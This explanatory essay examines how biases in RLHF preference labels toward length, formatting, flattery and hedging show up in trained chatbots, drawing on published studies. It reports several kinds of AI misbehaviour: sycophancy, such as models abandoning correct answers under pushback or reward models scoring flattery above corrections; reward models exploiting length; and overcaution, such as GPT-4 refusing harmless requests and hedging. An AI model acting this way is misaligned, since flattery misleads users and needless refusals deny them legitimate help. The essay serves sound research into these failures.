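# Reading flaws in human preference data from the behaviour of trained models

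## How preference data is made and how a model learns from it

Preference data records choices between answers. Each entry, called a preference pair, contains a prompt and two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Late in training, after a language model has learned to predict text, companies that build chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use this data to push the model towards answers that people like. This makes the model more useful, but it also produces unintended habits, such as long answers, bullet points, flattery and hedging (qualifying an answer or declining to commit to one).

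In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) gave 76 models 304 prompts for which a short reply is enough, and counted the characters each model wrote beyond the shortest sufficient answer. One prompt was "What is the largest planet in our solar system?" GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, answered in one word. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, named Jupiter and added bulleted facts about its mass and size. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model of about the same age, gave four bullets and a closing sentence that named Jupiter again. Across all the prompts, GPT-3.5-Turbo was the least wordy model. Newer models tended to write slightly more, though the correlation with release date was weak (r = 0.21).

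A model could have picked up this habit at any of several steps between a prompt and the finished model. A natural guess is that the people who compared answers during training kept picking the longer and tidier-looking one. If so, an outsider could learn something about their feedback from the model alone. That would be useful, because developers publish little about it. For Gemini, *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found no information on how Google trained or screened the people who made its labels, or on how much preference data it collected.

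### From prompts to preference pairs

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the pipeline behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Later pipelines keep much of its outline. Many of the prompts came from customers who had typed requests into a trial interface, and OpenAI's contractors wrote others. The contractors also wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. This step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), mostly teaches a model the form of an answer. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a model fresh from its first training is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush and then continues with unrelated scraps of web text, while a model that has been through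 the later stages gives two sentences and stops. The SFT model serves as the base policy, the model as it stands before preference training.

The next step is to build the response pool, the set of answers from which the compared pairs are drawn. For InstructGPT, SFT models wrote most of these answers and partly trained later versions wrote the rest. The pool limits what anyone can learn from the labels. If every answer has bullet points, for example, comparing the answers can't show what people think of bullet points.

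Then people compare the answers. OpenAI hired about 40 annotators through Upwork and the data company Scale AI, after a screening test, and had them rank between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. Four ranked answers yield six pairs, and nine yield 36. The annotators worked from labelling guidelines, which are written instructions on what to reward, and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. They agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, about the same rate as researchers on an earlier summarisation project.

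Developers now commonly buy such labels from vendors. Lambert describes a typical contract as lasting about six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The buyer and vendor agree on the guidelines beforehand, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones. Guidelines also change during a project, as Ouyang and colleagues say theirs did. One dataset can therefore contain labels made under several versions of the instructions, which makes it harder to trace a model's habit to a particular sentence in them.

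### From pairs to a trained model

A reward model turns the pairs into a score. It is usually a language model with a different final layer, one that outputs a single number r for any answer to a prompt. Developers fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1. The difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that A will win about 73 comparisons in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, since only the difference matters. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices in the data as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B, and the less likely label changes the scores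 more.

The same arithmetic shows how a reward model learns a labelling bias, a systematic tendency in the labels to favour a feature the developer did not mean to reward. If annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time across many pairs, the reward model fits their labels best by scoring the longer answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The formula doesn't include the annotators' reasons, so a real liking for detail, a habit of skimming and a badly worded guideline would all produce the same 0.41 if each led to the same 60%.

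In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the base policy then writes answers to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm shifts the model towards answers that score well. A penalty limits how far the model moves from the base policy. The balance between reward and penalty sets the tilt strength, β, and a larger β means a larger departure from the base policy. (Ouyang and colleagues use β for the weight on the penalty, which is the inverse, so their value of 0.02 corresponds to a tilt strength of 50.) In the ideal case, training multiplies the base policy's probability of each answer by an exponential function of the answer's reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, uses no separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to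 the rejected one. DPO relies on the same Bradley-Terry formula, so a labelling bias can enter the model this way too.

### Who, or what, makes the labels

Preference labels come from several sources, including paid contractors and users who vote. On compar:IA, a site run by the French government, a visitor types a question, reads two anonymous answers side by side and picks one. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, report more than 250,000 such votes by February 2026, from unpaid volunteers who need no account. About 89% of the data is in French, and schools and universities use the site heavily. The site's makers warn that the preferences depend on what people ask, who visits and who chooses to vote. Voters do not work from the kind of guidelines that contractors get, so a guideline error is unlikely to explain their choices.

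A growing share of labels comes from other language models, largely because they are cheaper. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a label from a leading model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while model data has little noise but a lot of bias. The claim that human data has little bias needs qualifying, because his own chapter on collecting human preferences warns of biases toward verbosity, formatting and flattery that can pass into the trained model.

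Some preference data involves no human judge. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes how its team built pairs for DPO. For each prompt, a large model, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, wrote one answer, and a small one, with 0.6 billion, wrote another. The team labelled the large model's answer as chosen and the small model's as rejected, without comparing the two. The method comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which argues that a model learns more from the difference in quality within a pair than from the quality of either answer. In the paper's main test, training on pairs of weak models' answers worked as well as training on the preference data for Tülu 3, an earlier open model, and scored 0.4 points higher on average. The Tülu 3 labels came from a model acting as judge.

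The Olmo team added further pairs with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the judge, and then found that both the earlier pairs and the new ones favoured length. The earlier pairs did so because large models write longer answers than small ones, and the new ones because the GPT judge tended to prefer longer answers. In about a fifth of the unfiltered pairs of each kind, the chosen answer was more than 500 tokens (word fragments) longer than the rejected one, and models trained on such data became wordy. To prevent this, the team capped the difference at 100 tokens for ordinary chat and multi-turn conversations. In informal tests, the team almost uniformly preferred the model with shorter answers, even though that model lost some points on mathematics benchmarks at this stage. No human annotators judged these pairs, so an outsider who attributed the original wordiness to annotators' taste would have been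 wrong.

Datasets that mix human and model labels are even harder to interpret. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, developers gathered existing preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Human annotators verified a "gold" portion under a strict protocol, and language models, guided by those human judgements, labelled a much larger "silver" portion. A habit learned from such a dataset might reflect what people liked, what a model predicted they would like, or something already present in one of the sources.

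### Four places where a habit can start

An unwanted habit in a trained model can come from the people who judge responses, the guidelines they follow, the set of responses they are given, or the learning process.

People can favour long answers because they like detail, or because they are in a hurry and take length as a sign of effort. Working conditions may also affect what they prefer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that annotators under sustained strain may start to reward different things, such as strong emotional validation early in an answer. If a whole workforce shares the same conditions, its judgements shift in the same direction, and averaging over many annotators will not remove the shift. So far this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. When a model does the judging, its preferences are used in place of people's.

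InstructGPT shows why it is hard to attribute a model's habit to its labelling guidelines. Ouyang and colleagues report that the model could still "give long hedging answers to simple questions", although their published guidelines list "not giving overly long or rambling answers" as part of being helpful. Those guidelines were for evaluating the finished model. When labelling the training data, annotators had put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, and OpenAI reversed that order for the final evaluations. The published excerpt therefore doesn't show what annotators were told about length when they labelled the training data, or whether they ignored their instructions.

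The response pool can create a habit in a model even if no judge prefers it, as happened with the Olmo pairs, where the better writer also wrote longer responses. Annotators who care only about accuracy will still pick mostly long answers if the accurate answers in the pool are long.

The learning process covers everything after the labels: the reward model, the optimiser and the base policy. A reward model may reward length because length is easy to detect and often goes along with quality. An optimiser may take a slight advantage for longer answers much further than any annotator would. The base policy may also favour long answers already, because of the example answers used in SFT. OpenAI's reward models predicted the choices of the annotators they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of other annotators 69.6% of the time. Much of the remaining error must be disagreement among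 people, but accuracy alone cannot separate that from a shortcut in the model.

### When a preference counts as a flaw

Even if a model's long answers do trace back to annotators who chose longer answers, those choices may not be mistakes. Someone who asks how to sleep better may prefer a page of grouped suggestions to one sentence about caffeine, and then the labels are right, at least for that person and that question. If the annotators were rushing and used length as a stand-in for quality, the fix is more time, better checks or different annotators. If they were faithfully following guidelines that said to reward thoroughness, someone has to rewrite the guidelines, because new annotators following them would produce the same result.

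*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws finer distinctions, using sixty years of survey research. Besides genuine preferences, it describes preferences that people construct on the spot, answers from people who have no opinion ("non-attitudes"), and artifacts of the measurement, such as a misread task. The researchers looked for all four in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers, by finding cases where one person had scored an identical exchange more than once. One annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it looked balanced the first time and evasive the second. Of 44 repeats that differed by at least 15 points, the researchers classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These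 proportions deserve some caution because the sample is small and the researchers separated the two classes mainly by whether the content gave anyone a reason to hold a view. Their finding that trivial exchanges produced only non-attitudes is therefore nearly true by definition.

Inconsistency of this kind would not by itself give a model a habit, because random choices bring the fitted scores of two answers closer together. The scores move apart only when choices lean in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues found such a lean in a second dataset, PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful prompts were. The less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not have used them to screen these people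 out. Repeating questions does not catch every problem either, because an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative, when the developer meant brief and practical, will give the same wrong answer every time.

"Wrong" there assumes that the developer's meaning is the one that counts. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that this depends on what the annotators are for. They may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for. OpenAI used annotators this way for InstructGPT, and its screening test selected them by their agreement with the researchers, with a soft cut-off at 75%. In this role, a sincere preference for long answers is an error if the researchers do not share it. Annotators may instead supply evidence about what is helpful, which is how Coyne reads Anthropic's 2022 work, where the researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret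 "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. A researcher's dislike of long answers is then no reason to overrule them. Or annotators may act as a representative sample of the public with some authority to decide how the system behaves, in which case a sincere majority preference for length carries weight even if the designers think it mistaken. Coyne complains that guidelines seldom say which role annotators have. If they are told only to check that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", some will apply what they take to be company policy, some their own standards and some the standards of their community, and the reward model is trained on all of these judgements as one set of labels.

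## Length, formatting, flattery and hedging: what the labels behind them show

Where a dataset is public, researchers can check whether the answers annotators chose are longer, more heavily formatted, more flattering or more hedged than the ones they rejected. For length, formatting and flattery, annotators' preferences mostly run in the same direction as the models' behaviour, but they are slight, often a few percentage points, while the models' tendencies are large. Whether annotators prefer more or less hedging depends on the task they were given.

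### Length

Researchers noticed early that RLHF made answers longer, and mostly attributed this to the optimiser. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how much of the improvement from RLHF came from longer answers. They used three datasets with different kinds of labels. In WebGPT, human annotators compared long answers to open questions. In Stack, the labels came from upvotes on answers to technical questions at Stack Exchange. RLCD used no human judges. A model wrote both answers in each pair, and the one it wrote under an instruction such as to be unhelpful was labelled as rejected.

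The team trained models with 7 billion parameters on each dataset. Average length rose from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. Reward rose too. To see how much of that rise came from length, the researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bins, so about 2% of the gain came from something other than length. The share not due to length was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers had been close to the length limit from the start. The WebGPT figure is somewhat uncertain, because the trained model's answers were so much longer that few bins held answers from both before and after training. A gentler run, with a tilt strength of about 8 instead of 25, still gave only 15%.

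Singhal and colleagues next dropped the reward model and rewarded answers only for coming close to a target length, such as 156 tokens on WebGPT. This model beat the SFT model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, against 58% for ordinary RLHF. On the other two datasets it matched ordinary RLHF or beat it by one percentage point. The judges were OpenAI models standing in for human annotators, and they may favour longer answers themselves, but that can't be the whole explanation. Picking the longest of eight SFT answers on WebGPT gave longer text than the length-trained model wrote (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the base policy ruled out padding and pushed the model towards fuller description.

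The labels favour longer answers only slightly, although results like these suggest that annotators strongly prefer them. WebGPT's annotators chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the Stack upvotes and 63.1% for RLCD. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 55.7% preference justifies scoring the longer answer only about 0.23 higher. Of the three datasets, WebGPT had the weakest preference for length but produced the model that depended on it most.

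This seems to be because the WebGPT reward model could learn little from the labels besides length. It predicted the annotators' choices only 61.5% of the time, and among answers to the same prompt its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. When the researchers balanced the data so that longer answers no longer won more often, accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance. On Stack, the reward model still got 61.9% right after balancing, and the model trained on it wrote answers of 148 tokens, shorter than before RLHF. The simulated judges preferred those answers to the ordinary RLHF model's 57% of the time. On RLCD, balancing barely changed the correlation with length, which fell from 0.67 to 0.62. How strongly a model comes to favour longer answers therefore depends on what else it can learn from the labels, as well as on how much the annotators like length.

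Those models and datasets are now old, but later and larger collections of human votes show a similar preference for longer answers. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted words in about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site that works much like compar:IA. Preferred answers averaged 192 words, 20% more than the 160 for rejected ones. In AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses GPT-4 as the judge, preferred answers averaged 325 words, 36% more than the 239 for rejected ones.

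Raw averages like these mix two things, since a stronger model may write longer answers and win for other reasons. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, describes a way to separate them. The site ranks models with the same Bradley-Terry formula that reward models use, fitting one strength, s, to each model. Style control adds a term for each style feature:

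P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

Each z is the difference between the two answers' values on one feature, divided by the sum of those values and then normalised. Dividing by the sum makes a 20-token gap count for more between short answers. Before normalisation, the result is 20/60, or about 0.33, for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, and 20/1,020, or about 0.02, for answers of 500 and 520 tokens. The regression then estimates the models' strengths and the γ coefficients together, so a model no longer gets credit for wins that the length of its answers would predict.

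The coefficient for length was 0.249. If two models were equally strong, an answer longer by one unit of normalised difference would get σ(0.249), or about 56%, of the votes. Eight months later, in April 2025, the same site, by then called LMArena, reported a coefficient of 0.238 in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, which added tone and emoji to the regression. The models on the site had changed in the meantime, but voters' preference for length had barely changed.

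Some experimental evidence also suggests that evaluators penalize short answers more than factual errors. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowdworkers, experts and language models to judge machine-written answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors sometimes got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

People do choose longer answers somewhat more often than not, and trained models do write at length, but the preference is weaker than the models' behaviour suggests. An outsider who judged the WebGPT annotators by the model that had more than doubled the length of its answers would have greatly overestimated their preference for longer answers.

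### Formatting

Formatting is easy to measure as the share of a model's answers with bold text, a list or a heading. Most of the public evidence on what people think of formatting comes from the same Arena votes. Zhang and colleagues found that preferred answers more often had bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. The differences were small. For example, exclamation marks appeared in 18.5% of preferred answers and 15.8% of rejected ones.

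The lean was typically stronger when GPT-4 made the labels, and it extended to emojis and links, which human voters did not favour. UltraFeedback, also labelled by GPT-4, showed weaker leanings than AlpacaEval. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 had to score instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness separately, and the researchers suggest that this kept formatting from affecting its judgements. The two datasets also draw on different response pools, which may explain some of the difference, but the comparison hints that the wording of a task can matter as much as who carries it out.

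To isolate the effect of formatting, the team took answers with a given pattern and removed it, creating counterfactual pairs that differed only in that pattern. A judge then compared the two versions in 200 pairs for each pattern. A judge unaffected by formatting would choose the formatted version 50% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with emojis 86.75% and the one with a list 75.75%. No people took this test, so the evidence on human formatting preferences comes from correlations in votes, where a bulleted answer may also be longer or better.

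Length accounts for much of the apparent preference for formatting. When LMSYS controlled for formatting alone, the coefficients were 0.111 for lists, 0.056 for bold text and 0.044 for headings. Adding length to the regression reduced them to 0.031, 0.019 and 0.024. The 2025 figures are similar, and the coefficient for emojis was very slightly negative (−0.004). Zhang and colleagues also found that voters don't favour emojis, though both results come from visitors to one site. If those voters are typical, a model that uses many emojis more likely learned to do so from a model judge or from its earlier training than from human votes.

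Small coefficients can still move a model many places in the ranking, because many models have nearly equal scores. The figures below are overall ranks from August 2024, before and after LMSYS applied each kind of control.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
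| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-4o mini, Grok-2 mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet shared sixth place before the ranking was adjusted for style. Afterwards, Grok-2 mini was 14 places below Sonnet. The two small models had been winning votes with long, neatly formatted answers, and a developer tuning a model to climb the unadjusted ranking would have had reason to copy that style. The top place did not change, so style alone doesn't explain which model leads.

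A slight bias in the labels can also be enough to give a reward model a strong one. Zhang and colleagues removed every pair in which an answer used lists from UltraFeedback and trained a reward model on the rest. It chose the version with a list in 51% of counterfactual pairs, which is close to chance. They then added pairs that differed only in having a list, with the list always marked as chosen. When these made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model chose the list 77.5% of the time. The same proportion of pairs favouring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. In the added pairs, the formatting was the only difference and the label always favoured it. The same number of ordinary votes would presumably have less effect, because the answers also differ in other ways.

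The starting figure for bold text, 57.5%, is odd because that reward model had seen no pairs containing bold text. When the researchers used the reward model to train a Llama 3 chat model that already tended to use bold text and lists, the chat model used both even more often. The reward model's preference pairs contained no formatted answers, so anyone who attributed the increase to labels favouring formatting would have been wrong.

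### Flattery

To recognise flattery, one has to know what the model would otherwise have answered. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) therefore tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, comparing each one's answers with and without a hint of what the user wanted to hear.

AI assistants gave warmer feedback on a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematics when the user said they liked it, and harsher feedback when the user said they disliked it. Claude 2 told a user who liked an argument about the colour of the sun that it was scientifically strong, but told a user who didn't like it that it rested on a flawed premise. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", GPT-4 changed its answer on 32% of questions and Claude 1.3 on 86%. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. A user's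 tentative suggestion of a wrong answer lowered Llama 2's accuracy by up to 27%. The assistants also went along with false attributions of famous poems, although they could name the right poet when asked directly.

All five had been trained with human feedback, so the researchers turned to labels, using the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public dataset of crowdworkers' choices. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each of 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more concise, funnier or more authoritative. (The appendix lists 24 questions, but the results combine two of them, on agreeing with what the user states and with what the user implies.) A logistic regression then predicted the crowdworkers' choices from the features:

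P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … )

Here φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are alike. Each α is the weight of that feature with the others held fixed. The regression was Bayesian. It started by assuming that each weight was probably close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative, then revised that assumption using the data. This gives a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single estimate. The starting assumption also keeps a feature from getting a large weight by chance.

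On 1,000 held-out pairs, the regression predicted the crowdworkers' choice 71.3% of the time. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data was right about 72% of the time. The difference is within the margin of error, which is nearly three points for a test of that size. Since a short list of describable features predicts these labels about as well as a large model does, it is reasonable to look at the regression's weights.

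No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though an authoritative tone sometimes ranked first when the researchers left out parts of the data or hid one of the features. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances. This suggests that crowdworkers rewarded both agreement and accuracy, and that flattery would win mainly where the two conflict.

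The feature is broader than flattery, however. GPT-4 had to judge which answer "agrees better with the preferences, biases, and beliefs" of the user. An answer that recommends vegetarian dishes to someone who asked for them agrees with the user's preferences, but it is just a good answer. The regression holds relevance and truthfulness fixed, as far as GPT-4 judged them correctly. This removes only some of the overlap, so the weight probably overstates the effect of flattery itself.

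A second experiment tested cases where agreeing with the user conflicted with being accurate. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions, from easy ones ("sound can travel through a vacuum") to hard ones ("the sun is yellow when viewed from space"), and sorted them into eight levels by how likely Claude 2 thought each was to be true. For each they prepared a flattering answer that agreed with the mistaken user, a bare correction and a correction with an explanation. To make the flattering answer as persuasive as they could, they had a model write 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

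The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the flattering answer above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored the explained correction above the flattering answer, but at the hardest level the flattery still won 45% of the time. Some of the 95% must therefore come from higher scores for detail, since a bare correction is also short and uninformative. The reward model's training data combined human judgements of helpfulness with model judgements of harmlessness.

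Crowdworkers then compared the flattering answers with the explained corrections, five people to each pair. They too tended to prefer the truth, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They could not use the internet or any other means of checking facts, and the flattering answers confirmed someone else's beliefs, so they had no vanity at stake. Their errors show how often people who don't know a subject accept a well-written falsehood, which is a different failing from enjoying agreement. The set is also small, and the researchers concede that some of the statements may be true.

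Sharma and colleagues got mixed results when they optimised against the Claude 2 reward model. They had a model write up to 32 answers to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. This reduced two of the three kinds of flattery they measured, but by less than when the reward model was told that the user wanted the truth. During its reinforcement learning, Claude 2 came to give more biased feedback and to repeat users' mistakes more often. It already flattered users before that stage began, so its earlier training must have contributed. Sharma and colleagues conclude that human preferences are likely one cause among several. That seems right, and it is a weaker claim than the one often attributed to the paper, that flattery comes from human raters.

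Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) study a subtler kind of flattery in *ELEPHANT*. They call it social sycophancy, which means protecting the user's self-image, for instance by offering emotional validation or leaving a doubtful premise unchallenged. On 3,027 requests for personal advice, 11 models validated the user in 72% of answers on average, compared with 22% for people. The team also took disputes from a Reddit forum where posters ask whether they behaved badly, and had GPT-4o rewrite each story from the other party's side. The models told both parties they were in the right in 48% of cases. GPT-5 did this in 22% of cases and GPT-4o in 40%. The GPT-4o tested was an earlier release than the one that became notorious for flattery.

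To test whether labels favour answers that validate the user, the researchers took about 1,400 advice queries from three preference datasets. Two-thirds came from PRISM, where people scored the answers, a quarter from LMSYS, where users voted, and the remaining 99 from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the labels. Preferred answers validated the user in 38% of cases and rejected ones in 33%. In 10,000 pairs from hh-rlhf, where most prompts are not about personal matters, the figures were 5% and 4%. Both differences were statistically significant. GPT-4o classified the answers and matched the majority of three human experts at least 83% of the time. Random classification errors would shrink a real difference rather than create one.

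The labels lean towards validating answers by five points, while the gap between models and people is fifty points. The two numbers are not directly comparable because the prompts differ, but the rejected answers may help explain the difference. A third of them were validating too, so reassurance was already common in the responses before annotators chose between them.

LMArena had a Google model classify the tone of each answer, and in its votes very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. This raw win rate doesn't adjust for the strength of the models or the length of the answers. In the full regression, the coefficients for tone were all much smaller than the one for length. Preferring a cheerful tone is also different from preferring agreement, since a voter can enjoy a warm answer that says they are wrong.

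### Hedging and confidence

Of the four behaviours, hedging matches the labels worst, though models clearly do it. In the same 3,027 requests for advice, Cheng and colleagues found that 84% of the models' answers avoided clear guidance, compared with 21% of people's. GPT-4o exceeded the human rate by 78 points and GPT-5 by 32. Hedging is as old as RLHF chatbots, since InstructGPT gave long, hedging answers to simple questions.

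Taken as a whole, the hh-rlhf labels seem to explain models' indirect answers. Chosen answers were indirect in 47% of cases and rejected ones in 41%. But hh-rlhf has two parts, one in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer and one in which they picked the more harmless one. When the researchers separated them, the pattern no longer held.

| Indirect answers in hh-rlhf | Chosen | Rejected |
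|---|---|---|
| Both parts together | 47% | 41% |
| Harmlessness part | 49% | 31% |
| Helpfulness part | 45% | 51% |

Crowdworkers choosing the more helpful answer leaned against hedging. All of the apparent preference for hedging came from the harmlessness data, where many prompts are requests for something risky and a vague answer may be safer than a clear one. A developer who trains one reward model on both parts could reward vagueness on average, unless the reward model learns to distinguish the two kinds of prompt. The finished model might then hedge about how to ask a neighbour to turn the music down, although nobody had rewarded hedging on such a question.

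The same split shows that an average can completely hide a preference in the labels. In the pooled data, chosen and rejected answers accepted the user's framing equally often (55%) because opposite differences in the two parts cancelled out. In the helpfulness part, chosen answers accepted it more often than rejected ones (79% against 60%). In the harmlessness part, they accepted it less often (31% against 49%), probably because many of them were refusals.

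Sharma and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the helpfulness data with a different method. An authoritative tone, which they defined as confident or forceful writing that "may not adequately express nuance", was sometimes the strongest predictor of the crowdworkers' choices. Because both analyses use the same dataset, this result is more a check on the method than a second piece of evidence, but it does weaken the case that helpfulness labels cause hedging.

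Part of the puzzle may be that hedging can mean either declining to tell someone what to do or admitting that a factual answer might be wrong. The assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested rarely admitted that they might be wrong. GPT-4's stated confidence in its factual answers averaged 98.9%, and Claude 1.3's averaged 90.6%. GPT-4's average stayed the same after a user challenged its answers, although it had often changed them. This overconfidence would be expected if annotators liked an authoritative tone. Termignon and colleagues suspect that voters on compar:IA do, and warn that confident answers may beat equally good cautious ones, but they did not measure this.

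The same model can therefore give vague answers to personal questions and overconfident answers to factual ones for different reasons. The labels examined so far fit the overconfidence fairly well. They fit the vagueness where harmlessness was the goal, but elsewhere only weakly at best, as in the advice queries from PRISM, LMSYS and UltraFeedback, where 58% of preferred answers and 54% of rejected ones were indirect.

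### From a lean in the labels to an annotator's reasons

Suppose 56% of votes go to the longer of two equally good answers. Every voter might slightly prefer more detail. Alternatively, 12% of voters might always pick the longer answer without reading either, while the other 88% ignore length and split evenly, which also gives 12 + 44 = 56%. A reward model would learn the same thing in both cases, but only the second could be fixed by finding the careless voters and dropping their votes.

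Telling the two apart takes many votes from the same person, and a site without accounts, such as compar:IA, can't easily link those votes. Termignon and colleagues acknowledge that some visitors may not read both answers and may go by length, tone or formatting instead, which the site can't observe. They add that a model's reply speed could also sway people.

Even when people really do prefer answers with a certain feature, the reason may be something else that comes with it. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning problem, where an answer that works through the steps is both longer and more likely to be right. Style control doesn't solve this, because it attributes to style whatever style predicts. It therefore reduces the credit given to a model whose answers are long because they explain things well, as well as to one whose answers are padded.

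Users' requests can also tilt votes towards a particular style. In the Arena data, very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena thinks many of the users who received these answers had asked the chatbot to roast them. If so, they were rewarding the model for following instructions rather than for rudeness itself, and a developer who trained the rudeness out would have made the model worse.

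Experiments can rule out explanations that correlations leave open. In the misconception test, the judges were not the people being flattered, so enjoyment of being flattered can't explain their choices. The results also suggested help with checking facts as a remedy. Inserting deliberate errors is informative too, but the results can be ambiguous. Someone who rates a false answer above a short one may have missed the error, or may have seen it and minded it less than the brevity. Asking annotators to mark errors separately from choosing a winner would distinguish the two.

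The obvious experiment is to show people counterfactual pairs that differ in length or formatting, like those Zhang and colleagues gave to GPT-4 Turbo. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting, but its successor's 2025 analysis of tone was still observational.

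## How developers traced habits to guidelines and reward signals

Outsiders can study only the labels that developers publish. Developers also have the guidelines, the reward signals and the half-trained versions of the model, and they can change one of these and train again. Several have described a habit in their own model and named the instruction or reward they think produced it, but few have run the experiment that would confirm it.

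### Instructions to annotators

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. The model answered that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed uncertain factors, such as the density of the ball and the material of the pumpkin, before mentioning that the pumpkin might break. The researchers comment that the pumpkin would probably explode. They suspect that the model hedges partly "because we instruct labelers to reward epistemic humility", meaning an admission of what one doesn't know. On this account, the annotators followed OpenAI's instructions, and the reward model learned to give hedged answers higher scores even when a question has a fairly clear answer.

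Ouyang and colleagues presented this explanation as a suspicion and offered little evidence for it. They picked the pumpkin prompt to illustrate the fault and did not report how often annotators preferred a hedged answer to a direct one. Anthropic's crowdworkers, who mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" meant, leaned against indirect answers. That fits the suspicion, but they were different people comparing different answers. To fix the fault, Ouyang's team proposed collecting prompts designed to make the model fail. They expected a dramatic improvement but did not test the idea.

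InstructGPT also tended to accept false premises. When someone asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there was no clear answer but many theories. This resembles the pumpkin answer, but the researchers attributed it instead to the small number of training prompts that contained false premises. An outsider who saw only the two answers would probably have called both hedging and blamed the same guideline.

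A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described a model that could be too cautious, "refusing innocuous requests or excessively hedging". When a user asked where to find cheap cigarettes, an early version declined on the grounds that cigarettes were illegal or harmful. According to the report, such behaviour "can arise when instructions to labelers were underspecified", but it does not link the behaviour to any particular gap in the instructions.

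To fix this, OpenAI had GPT-4, rather than annotators, sort each answer using a rubric, a written list of criteria. The classes included a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, disallowed content and a safe reply. During RLHF, the model being trained earned extra reward for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The later version suggested four ways to buy cheaper cigarettes and warned about smoking at the start and end of its answer. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 answered disallowed requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5. That figure compares two whole models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the new reward, and it doesn't measure excessive caution.

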